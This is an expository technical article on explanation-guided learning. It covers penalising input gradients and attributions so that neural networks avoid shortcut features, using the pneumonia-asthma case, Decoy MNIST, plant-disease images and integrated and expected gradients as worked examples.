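# Training Models to Match Reference Explanations and Gradients

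## Why train a model on its explanations

Explanation-guided learning is a family of training methods that aim to make machine-learning models give right answers for reasons that still hold when conditions change. In ordinary supervised training, a developer gives the model inputs with the correct outputs, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until a measure of error called the loss is small. In explanation-guided learning, the developer also computes how much the model relies on each part of an input, and the loss increases when this reliance differs from a reference supplied by a person or another model. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists other names for the idea, including explanation supervision and explanation alignment.

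### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up the features with one weight each. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

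The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that asthmatics also tend to seek treatment sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses the case to argue for training models on their explanations, but mistakenly gives the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital. The outcome was death, and readmission is the subject of a separate study in the paper by Caruana and colleagues.

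More data of the same kind would not have helped. The data set that Caruana and colleagues analysed covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-rays, but none of the features records treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the asthmatic patients died, against 11% of patients overall. Asthma might protect people, or it might raise the risk to 25% and intensive care might bring it down to 5%. Both accounts imply the same death rates in the records. They differ only in the death rate they imply for asthmatic patients whom the hospital sends home, and the records contain few such patients.

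Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, attributes the difficulty to learning from examples alone. He borrows a parable in which a father points out sports cars from a bridge and his son concludes that a sports car is a red car. When people teach each other, they usually explain their answers, but a model gets only questions and answers.

Ross and colleagues also built an artificial data set that two rules classify equally well. Each image is five by five pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ; in the other class, neither holds. A network can therefore classify every image correctly using either the corners or the top row. Their network learned to use the corners every time they retrained it from new random weights. Both rules fit the labels perfectly, so the preference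 must come from the network and the training procedure. Ross and colleagues suspect that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

The wrong rule fits the pneumonia data better than the right one. Because the features omit treatment, a model that scores asthma as protective fits the recorded deaths better than one that scores it as dangerous. A developer who corrects the rule should therefore expect to lose some accuracy on data like the training set.

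A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut, so they cannot expose it. Researchers therefore use a shifted test, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For example, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise clothing in images where a small coloured square usually matched the item, then tested them on images with the squares assigned at random.

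A simple model is easy to repair once someone spots a bad rule. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its developers could fix this by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero. A neural network spreads the effect of asthma over many weights. Caruana and colleagues mention other repairs, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma feature, but each fixes only one known fault, and the networks were ruled out because of faults nobody knew about. For example, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant patients had received unusually aggressive care. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the data, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that aggressive care was again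 the cause. Deleting a feature may also leave part of its effect in place, because a retrained model can recover it through correlated features.

### Input gradients and attributions

To do for a neural network what the edited weight does for logistic regression, a developer needs a measure of what the network relies on. The simplest is the input gradient: the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input features, which show how small changes in each feature would move the output. Consider an invented risk score with three features,

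f(a, r, s) = 0.3a + 0.5r − 0.4s,

where a is the patient's age in decades past 50, r is the breathing rate above normal in tens of breaths per minute, and s is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. The input gradient is (0.3, 0.5, −0.4). One more decade of age raises the score by 0.3, and asthma lowers it by 0.4.

An attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to an output. One kind is the input gradient, and another multiplies each derivative in that gradient by the feature's value. For an 80-year-old asthmatic patient with r = 1, the products are 0.9 for age, 0.5 for breathing and −0.4 for asthma, which add up to the patient's score of 1.0. For the same patient without asthma, the product for asthma is zero, but the derivative is still −0.4. The two attributions can therefore differ on whether the model "uses" asthma for a given patient,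 and a developer who constrains one does not automatically constrain the other.

In a linear model, the input gradient is the same for every patient. If we add a term 0.2as to the score, so that the effect of asthma depends on age, the derivative for asthma becomes −0.4 + 0.2a, which is −0.4 at age 50 and +0.2 at age 80. We then have to compute explanations for each patient separately, and a reference that suits one patient may be wrong for another.

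Gradients can also be taken with respect to a model's weights instead of its inputs. In the linear score, the derivatives of the output with respect to the three weights are the patient's features, (3, 1, 1) for the asthmatic patient of 80. Training algorithms use the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights to update them. The term "gradient matching" is used for both kinds of gradient. Some researchers use it to mean making two data sets produce the same weight gradients, for example when they construct a small synthetic data set to stand in for a large one. In work on explanations, it means training a model so that its input gradients, and usually its outputs, equal those of a target model.

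A penalty on input gradients contains derivatives with respect to the inputs, and to shrink it, the training algorithm must differentiate it with respect to the weights. In 1999, Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* showed how to do this exactly for a wide range of networks, using a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary weight gradient. Standard software now does it automatically.

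### The training objective

Most methods in the field minimise some version of the following sum:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × distance(model's explanation, reference explanation).

The prediction loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The other term, the explanation penalty, is weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Gao and colleagues add a term for general properties an explanation should have, such as relying on few features. Ross and colleagues use input gradients as the explanation and penalise them at features a person has marked as irrelevant.

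In the linear score, the prediction loss and the explanation penalty are smallest at different weights on asthma. Let w be that weight, and suppose the prediction loss near its minimum is ½(w + 0.4)², so that training on the labels alone gives w = −0.4. A clinician asks for the asthma derivative, which is w, to be zero, so the penalty is λw². The sum of the two terms is smallest at w = −0.4/(1 + 2λ), which is about −0.13 for λ = 1 and −0.02 for λ = 10. The penalty shrinks the effect but never fully removes it, because a slightly negative w still gives a lower prediction loss than w = 0.

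Researchers added derivatives to the loss well before explanations became a research subject. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) penalised the size of gradients with respect to the input, so that small changes to an input would barely change the output. At about the same time, *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues) trained networks to match prescribed derivatives in chosen directions, for example a derivative of zero in the direction in which a handwritten digit rotates slightly.

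### Where references come from

Many references are masks that people draw. A radiologist who diagnoses cancer from a scan can outline the suspicious area. That outline is a rationale, the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. Gao and colleagues describe two difficulties with such masks. First, a mask usually has only two values, relevant or not, whereas a model's explanation consists of continuous values, so the developer has to decide how to compare them. Second, annotators draw coarsely and leave things out, so a penalty that enforces their outlines exactly can reduce a model's use of features it needs. The pneumonia case suggests a third difficulty, which is that a mask can't specify whether a feature should raise or lower the predicted risk. Marking asthma as irrelevant pushes its effect towards zero, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

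Domain knowledge sometimes supplies scores that grade features by importance. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by Talies and colleagues on networks that locate the tip of a crack in a material, where the target explanation comes from the physical stress field around the tip. Few problems have a theory good enough to produce such scores.

A model can also be trained to match another model's gradients. A curve that must pass through a few known points can vary widely between them, but it can vary much less if its slope at each point is also known. In the early 1990s, Mitchell and Thrun used this idea in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* to train a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting walls or an obstacle. They had already trained networks to predict the effect of each of the robot's actions. After each run, they used these networks to reconstruct the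 sequence of events, then applied the chain rule to calculate how the final reward changed with each feature of the earlier states. They trained a new function to estimate the value of an action, using both these slopes and the rewards the robot had received as targets.

The accuracy of the slopes depends on the model they come from, so Mitchell and Thrun gave them less weight wherever the action networks had predicted the observed states badly. They compared nine sets of action networks, trained on 5 to 8,192 examples per action. With accurate networks, the robot learned from fewer runs than it needed with rewards alone. This advantage shrank as the networks became less accurate, until the robot performed about the same as it did without slopes. Later work on gradient matching, often called Sobolev training, applies the idea to target models in general.

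### The premise

All of this depends on a link between a model's explanation and its behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In explanation-guided learning, researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with human rationales. They test faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, by checking whether the model's output depends on the features the explanation highlights. An explanation of the pneumonia model that listed asthma as a reason for low risk would be faithful but implausible, and leaving asthma out would make it more plausible to a doctor but unfaithful. The 2020 paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its output may well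 be convincing, but it isn't guaranteed to describe how the other model made those decisions.

Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to match domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. They regard input gradients as necessarily faithful, which is true by definition for very small changes to an input, but the changes that matter are often large. Suppose that asthma enters a risk score through the term −0.4(3s² − 2s³), where s is 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for the rest. The derivative is zero at both values, so a penalty on it is zero for the entire training set, even though asthma still lowers a patient's score by 0.4. A linear model cannot have a zero derivative for asthma and still use asthma in its score, but a neural network can. Whether training produces such a network is an empirical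 question.

Gao and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies still judged the quality of explanations separately from task performance, which leaves untested the premise that better explanations improve performance. Dembinsky and colleagues measured both in 2026. In their image experiments, penalties on explanations clearly made the explanations more plausible, but the performance gains on test data that differed from the training data were smaller and less consistent.

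## Penalising sensitivity to features marked irrelevant

Researchers still extend the input-gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues published in 2017 and use it as a baseline. The penalty requires a mask for each annotated training example, with a 1 for every feature that should not affect the label and a 0 for the rest.

### The loss, term by term

For a classifier that assigns a probability to each class, the loss is

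L = Σₙ −log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙ(k) )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here xₙⱼ is feature j of training example n, yₙ is the example's correct class, pₙ(k) is the probability the model assigns to class k, Aₙⱼ is the mask entry, and the θᵢ are the model's weights.

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the usual prediction loss for classifiers. It is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The last term, often called weight decay, is also standard and keeps the weights small. The middle term is the explanation penalty. It adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, takes the derivative of the sum with respect to each masked feature, and squares each derivative so that its sign doesn't matter. Ross and colleagues also tried using the log probability of the predicted class alone, which worked about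 as well but gave slightly less stable results.

A developer could instead reward large gradients at the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a good model often has small gradients there. If a network already classifies an image as a 7 with very high confidence, changing one pixel of the 7 should barely change its output. The gradient at an irrelevant feature should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be at a relevant one.

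Each example has its own mask, rather than one list of irrelevant features for the whole data set, because a feature may matter in one context and not in another. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the masked features because people draw masks imprecisely. A penalised model can still use a wrongly masked feature if it helps enough in predicting the labels. An example whose mask is all zeros is trained as usual. A mask of all ones penalises sensitivity to every feature, and Ross showed in 2018 that this is the same as Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation if the penalty covers only the log probability of the correct class.

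The penalty contains derivatives, so training requires a second differentiation. This noticeably increases memory use and training time, but the increase is manageable on current hardware. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) added a similar penalty to an image network, which raised memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes and the time for one pass through the training data from 140 to 150 seconds. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2017 loss on three larger image models and two data sets, and each pass took between 1.4 and 3 times as long as in ordinary training.

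### Two features that always agree

A model with two features illustrates the penalty's effect. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let p, the probability of class 1, be the logistic function of the score, 1/(1 + e^−score). Suppose x₁ is the genuine feature, x₂ is a shortcut, and the two are equal in every training example, either both 1 or both −1. The score is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the training data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. If the labels agree with x₁ in 88% of cases, the best-fitting sum is 2.

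The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore have the same cross-entropy. On a shifted test example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they give scores of 2, 0 and −2, so the first model predicts class 1, the second gives both classes equal probability and the third predicts class 0. Ordinary weight decay penalises (1, 1) least, because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0².

Now mask x₂. The derivative of log p with respect to x₂ is (1 − p)w₂, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw₂. They add up to (1 − 2p)w₂, so the penalty for one example is

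λ(1 − 2p)²w₂².

With p at 0.88, the penalty is about 2.3λ for the weights (0, 2), 0.58λ for (1, 1) and zero for (2, 0). Any positive λ therefore leads to w₂ = 0, apart from a slight pull from weight decay. Even a weak penalty can determine the solution here because these weights all fit the labels equally well. In the pneumonia example, the penalty conflicted with fitting the labels, so it could only shrink the effect of asthma.

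The factor (1 − 2p)² is zero at p = 0.5, so a model can avoid the penalty while still depending on the shortcut. The weights (−1, 1) do this by giving a score of zero on every training example. On the shifted example they give a score of −2 and the wrong class. The cross-entropy rules out this solution as long as it has some influence, but the factor still affects the path that training takes. At the starting weights (1, 1), the penalty pushes w₂ down and also pushes w₁ down about a fifth as hard, because a smaller w₁ makes the model less confident. With more than two classes, the penalty is zero when the model gives every class the same probability.

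Models trained with gradient penalties show signs of this. When Ross and colleagues made λ₁ so large that the cross-entropy hardly counted, their network did no better than random guessing. Ross later penalised the gradients at all features and found that these networks tended to assign higher probabilities than other networks to the classes they did not predict. With a very strong penalty, training found regions of the input space, usually near the edges of the training data, where the network's gradients could be zero.

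Penalising the gradient of the probability itself would open a different loophole. In the two-feature model that gradient is p(1 − p)w₂, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At p = 0.99 the squared factor on w₂ is about 0.0001, compared with 0.96 for the summed log probabilities, so a model could keep its shortcut and avoid most of the penalty by making very confident predictions. This may be partly why log probabilities performed best for Ross and colleagues.

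### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data sets to which they had added a known shortcut. All the experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey square, four pixels wide, to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, from 255 (white) for a 0 down to 30 (nearly black) for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random. On the original digits, the network classified 96% of test images correctly. Trained on the images with squares, it reached 99.6% on the training data but only 55% on the test images with random shades. Masking the squares returned accuracy on those test images to the level reached on the original digits.

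Iris-Cancer joins two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 examples has 4 measurements of an iris flower and 30 measurements of a breast tumour, and either set predicts the label. The network's accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits into training and test data, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test data. Networks trained with the iris measurements masked had almost the same accuracy whether or not the test data included them.

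These conditions were favourable because the masks covered the whole shortcut and nothing else, every training example had one, and the remaining features were sufficient for the task. The same paper also tested fewer masks on artificial colour images whose class could be determined from either the corner pixels or the top row. Masking the corners made the network switch to the top row, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every small batch of training images included annotated ones, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and mask counts, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a penalty that is too weak or applied to too few images may only reduce the network's reliance on a shortcut.

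The colour images also gave an early indication that masks can reduce the amount of labelled data needed. With a mask on everything except the four corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training. That mask penalises all but 12 of the 75 input numbers, and those 12 carry the easier rule. Masking everything except the top row also helped. Masking only the corners, however, made learning harder and reduced accuracy until the training set was fairly large. It removed the easy rule without indicating which of the other 21 pixels carried the difficult one.

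### Setting the strength of the penalty

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this procedure favours a λ₁ close to zero, because the model that uses the shortcut scores best.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equally large, rather than choosing it by validation accuracy. In their tests, accuracy on the shifted test also peaked at this balance, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. For most of their experiments, the rule gave λ₁ = 1,000.

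That number does not carry over to other problems, because the penalty depends on the units of the features. If a developer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every derivative shrinks by a factor of 255 and the penalty by a factor of about 65,000, although the model behaves the same. Nagano and colleagues, whose penalty differs in its details, got stable results with coefficients between 0.01 and 0.09. Comparing the sizes of the two terms avoids the problem of units, but it is still a rule of thumb, and the coefficient that balances them may be too small to remove a particular shortcut.

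### Searching for other rules without masks

Often nobody knows which features to mask. For this case, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models, each of which has to avoid the features the previous ones relied on. The first model trains without masks. For each training example, the procedure finds the features whose gradients are at least two thirds as large as the largest one, usually 2% to 5% of all features, and masks them. It trains a second model with these masks, masks the features with that model's largest gradients too, and repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert inspects the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons. The expert can also start by reviewing the examples on which the models disagree.

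On the colour images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance, the correct result because the data contain only two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the iris measurements, while later models had lower training accuracy but higher accuracy on the test without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition brought accuracy on the shifted test back to the baseline, but by the last repetition some models had started to use the grey squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words differed between models and were still mostly intuitive, but test accuracy was unstable.

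In both planted cases the better model had the lower training accuracy, so the expert has to choose by looking at the explanations. This is easy when the explanation highlights a grey square in a corner, but much harder when individual features mean little to a person, as with most pixels or the numbers that encode a word.

The search can also fail when a model uses several features at once, as Ross showed with a problem much like the two-feature model above. Ordinary training gives both features similar weights, so both have large gradients and the procedure masks both. Every later model then has a penalty on all its inputs, and none is forced to differ from the others. Ross instead trained the models together and penalised the similarity between their gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. This penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, as they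 are for the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the two-feature model. Other pairs, such as (3, −1) and (0.5, 1.5), also meet this condition, but weight decay favours the first pair because its squared weights have the smallest sum.

### Correcting explanations in rounds

Drawing masks for a whole data set in advance takes a lot of work, and much of it goes into features that the model would never have used. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, instead put a person into the training loop, an approach they call explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the algorithm selects an example and shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the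 irrelevant parts. The model then retrains on this feedback, and the rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

A correction can be used in training either as a mask for the 2017 loss or to generate counterexamples, which are copies of the example that keep its label but have new values, such as random ones, in the parts the person marked. In the two-feature model, if a person flags x₂ in the example (1, 1), the algorithm would add examples such as (1, −1) and (1, 0.3), also labelled class 1. The two features no longer agree, so the labels themselves now favour w₂ = 0. Counterexamples also work for models without gradients, such as decision trees, but the developer must know how to change the marked part without spoiling the rest.

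Both methods worked about equally well on images of clothing with grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST. A network without corrections was 48% accurate on the shifted test. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%, as did the penalty. A program simulated the person's feedback, which was always complete and correct. In 2026 experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, altering the data improved behaviour more than penalising explanations did.

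The main application was a real problem in plant research. The team photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel. The camera recorded many wavelengths besides visible light. A network told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious because half the infected samples had no visible symptoms. The explanations showed that the network recognised infected samples largely by the gel, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

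A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the team masked it in all the images. Because this one decision covered the whole data set, the experiment tested the penalty more than the round-by-round exchange. The team also changed the loss to use the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the raw pixels. That layer retains information about where things are in the image. After retraining, the explanations highlighted leaf tissue and often the disease spots. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

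The researchers had no test images without the telltale gel, so they made some by replacing the background. When they filled it with the average colour of the training backgrounds, the original network was 81% accurate and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average colour of whole training images, the accuracies were 50% and 82%. The corrected network was better both times, but by how much depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of fill colour. A second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, kept using the background to some extent under all the settings the team tried. These photographs lack the wavelengths that the first network mainly relied on after correction.

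Schramowski and colleagues also asked 106 people to watch a simulated model learn a simple rule about black and white squares. All participants saw the same predictions, which became perfectly accurate by the end. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. People who saw no explanations trusted the accurate model, but wrong explanations lowered trust. The participants did not correct anything, so the study gives little evidence of how well people would correct explanations. Schramowski and colleagues leave open how many rounds a person needs, and they note that the method assumes both faithful explanations and reliable feedback. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) extends the approach to explanations based on a causal model, which the user's corrections bring closer to the true causes.

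### What recent work keeps and changes

The 2017 penalty checks the gradient only at the training examples. A model can have a zero gradient at those points and still respond to larger changes, as in the pneumonia example, where the derivative for asthma was zero at both 0 and 1. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address this by varying the masked features within a set distance of each example and penalising the largest gradient they find. In the asthma example, the derivative reaches −0.6 halfway between 0 and 1, so searching within a distance of 0.5 would reveal the dependence.

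Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it. Two of their methods, random sampling and a gradient-guided search, can miss the maximum, while a third computes an upper bound that may be too high. The table compares the upper-bound version with the 2017 loss. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy averaged over groups of test examples, followed by the accuracy on the worst group, where a shortcut does the most harm.

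| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 / 22.4 | 82.0 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
| 2017 loss | 92.2 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 64.8 |
| Upper-bound version | 97.0 / 94.7 | 85.4 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

In the skin lesion dataset, the shortcut is a coloured patch that appears in about half of the benign images. The 2017 loss improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network trained with this loss had become insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion. The upper-bound version avoided this problem, but in their tests on Decoy MNIST and a similar set of skin images, its accuracy dropped quickly when the network's size changed.

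Their results also cast doubt on how much the masks contribute to the accuracy of the 2017 loss. On Decoy MNIST, its accuracy did not change when they kept weight decay at its best setting and reduced the share of images with masks, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. They concluded that weight decay either accounts for most of the benefit of many earlier methods or is at least indispensable to them. The two-feature model suggests how this could happen. Weight decay spreads the weight evenly over features that carry the same information, so if nine genuine features agreed with the shortcut, the shortcut would keep only a tenth of the total weight. The network trained only on labels had no weight decay, so the first two rows of the table differ in more than the masks.

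Two other results are evidence that the masks help. In 2017 Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without masks, so weight decay cannot explain the rise from 55% to the baseline. Nagano and colleagues compared different masks on a network trained to locate birds in photographs. Only penalising the pixels outside the bird improved the score, from 62.3% without a gradient penalty to 65.1%. Penalising all pixels lowered it to 61.1%, and penalising random pixels lowered it to 60.5%.

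Nagano and colleagues trained on synthetic images, made by pasting part of one photograph into another or by having an image generator change the background. They know which pixels belong to the object from how each image was made, so nobody has to draw the masks. For generated backgrounds, they penalise the gradient of the correct class's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the two-feature model this gives λw₂², without the factor that vanishes at p = 0.5. On Waterbirds, a data set in which the background usually matches the type of bird, training on generated images raised accuracy from 62.2% to 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7%. On two data sets without such a strong planted shortcut, the penalty added less than one percentage point.

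The two papers differ on how accurate a mask has to be. Nagano and colleagues enlarged or shrank the object region by up to 30% and lost less than one point. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks that spread over relevant features did the most damage, and they advise developers to prioritise the quality of masks over their number. They also acknowledge that, even with better masks, a model may rely more heavily on the remaining shortcuts if the masks cover only some of them.

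Chen and colleagues object to suppressing everything outside a mask equally, since some of it may be useful context. Their method ranks the regions of an image by influence. It penalises the top region only if it lies outside the object, and applies a milder penalty to lower-ranked regions that add too much. In their comparison with ordinary training, the 2017 loss changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.2 points and their method by 0 to +5.4 points. They used ordinary test images instead of a shifted test, so these figures are little evidence about reliance on shortcuts. Ranking the regions is also slow. For one model, a pass through the training data took almost eight minutes, compared with 43 seconds for ordinary training and 107 seconds for the 2017 loss.

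## Choosing which explanation to constrain

The 2017 penalty can miss a feature that matters only over larger changes to the input, such as asthma in the curved term −0.4(3s² − 2s³). Ghitu and colleagues searched around each example for larger gradients, while other researchers replaced the gradient with an attribution that covers these larger changes. This attribution must be differentiable with respect to the weights and fast enough to compute during training.

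### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares an input x with a baseline x′, an uninformative input such as a black image. It averages each feature's derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For an asthmatic patient and a baseline of s = 0, the derivative at position α is −2.4α(1 − α). Its average is −0.4, which is the whole effect of asthma. In general, the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

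Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at points along the line, usually 20 to 300. Training can differentiate each gradient as it does in the 2017 penalty, but the computation grows with the number of points. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a classifier of toxic comments in 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with 10 points and 30 minutes with 50.

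Liu and Avci's penalty pushed the attributions of identity terms towards zero. The ordinary classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the two probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. On artificial sentences made by filling the same templates with different identity terms, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.952. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder instead gave an AUC of 0.930. The penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary comments.

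Developers also use integrated gradients to produce references. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common procedure for small language models, in which developers train a model, compute its attributions on the training data, and use those attributions as the reference when training again. The reference can pass on the first model's biases.

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, a penalty misses any reliance on black pixels. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) set out to solve this problem in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*.

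Positive and negative effects can also cancel along the line. In the earlier score, −0.4s + 0.2as, the effect of asthma depends on age. For a 90-year-old asthmatic patient (a = 4), asthma raises the score by 0.4. But from a baseline of a = 0 and s = 0, the derivative for asthma runs from −0.4 to +0.4 and averages zero, so the whole increase is attributed to age. A penalty on the asthma attribution would be zero for this patient, though not for younger ones.

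### Expected gradients and priors without masks

Erion and colleagues replaced the fixed baseline with examples from the training data. Their attribution, expected gradients, is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over random reference examples x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. If 10% of patients have asthma, the curved asthma term gets an attribution of −0.36 for an asthmatic patient and +0.04 for anyone else, so both kinds of patient now contribute to the penalty.

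During training, the method needs only one random draw per example, which adds one gradient computation per step. The errors of single draws partly average out over many steps, much as the errors of small batches do in ordinary training.

A single draw is still a poor estimate of the attribution. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) showed that it loses completeness and most of the other formal properties of integrated gradients. The noise also changes what a squared penalty measures, because the average square of a noisy estimate is its squared mean plus its variance. With one draw, the penalty reaches zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere on the lines between examples that differ in the feature. This condition is stricter than zero attribution, and it would penalize the effect of asthma in the 90-year-old patient.

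Hesse and colleagues showed that many image networks need only one gradient to compute integrated gradients exactly if the constant that each layer adds, called a bias, is removed. Without these constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equals the gradient times the input. On the ImageNet photo collection, removing the constants lowered the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses from 92.6% to 91.1% for one network and by less than a percentage point for two others. In a test on medical data, expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match this method. Because the method still uses a zero baseline, it gives black pixels no importance.

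Erion and colleagues call any penalty on attributions an attribution prior, and their own priors need no mask. One encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions by penalizing the sum of the absolute differences between those attributions. A network could reduce this penalty by shrinking all its attributions without changing its predictions, so they first divide the attributions by their standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this prior more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker version kept clean accuracy at 92.5% but improved accuracy under noise only slightly.

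Another prior concentrates the attributions on a few features by rewarding a high Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality economists use for incomes. Erion and colleagues tested it by predicting ten-year survival from 118 medical features with only 100 training patients, and repeated the experiment with 200 random samples. The prior gave better predictions than penalties on the weights or an L1 penalty on the raw gradients, which adds up their absolute values.

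A third experiment used a map of interacting genes to predict how leukaemia patients would respond to drugs. The prior penalised differences between the attributions of related genes and improved predictions for patients outside the training data. Neither a randomised map nor the same penalty on raw gradients gave a significant improvement. The gain therefore depended on both the biological knowledge and the choice of attribution.

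### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores a group of features, such as all the pixels in a patch. As an input passes through the network, the method splits each layer's output into β, the part it credits to the group, and γ, the rest. At the last layer, β is the group's score, and β + γ is the network's normal output. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalised the distance between the group's score and a target, such as zero for an irrelevant patch. Computing the score requires no derivatives, so training needs only first derivatives.

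Training with contextual decomposition was only slightly faster than with expected gradients in its developers' own test on Decoy MNIST. A pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds, compared with 17.8 for expected gradients, 11.2 for the 2017 loss and 4.7 for ordinary training. The method saves time when a developer trains only the last layers of an existing network, because the scores up to that point can be computed once and stored. When Erion and colleagues trained all the layers of a network on skin images, they found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory. Contextual decomposition also needs a separate rule for each type of layer. It is impractical for scoring every pixel because each group of features it scores requires an extra pass through the network.

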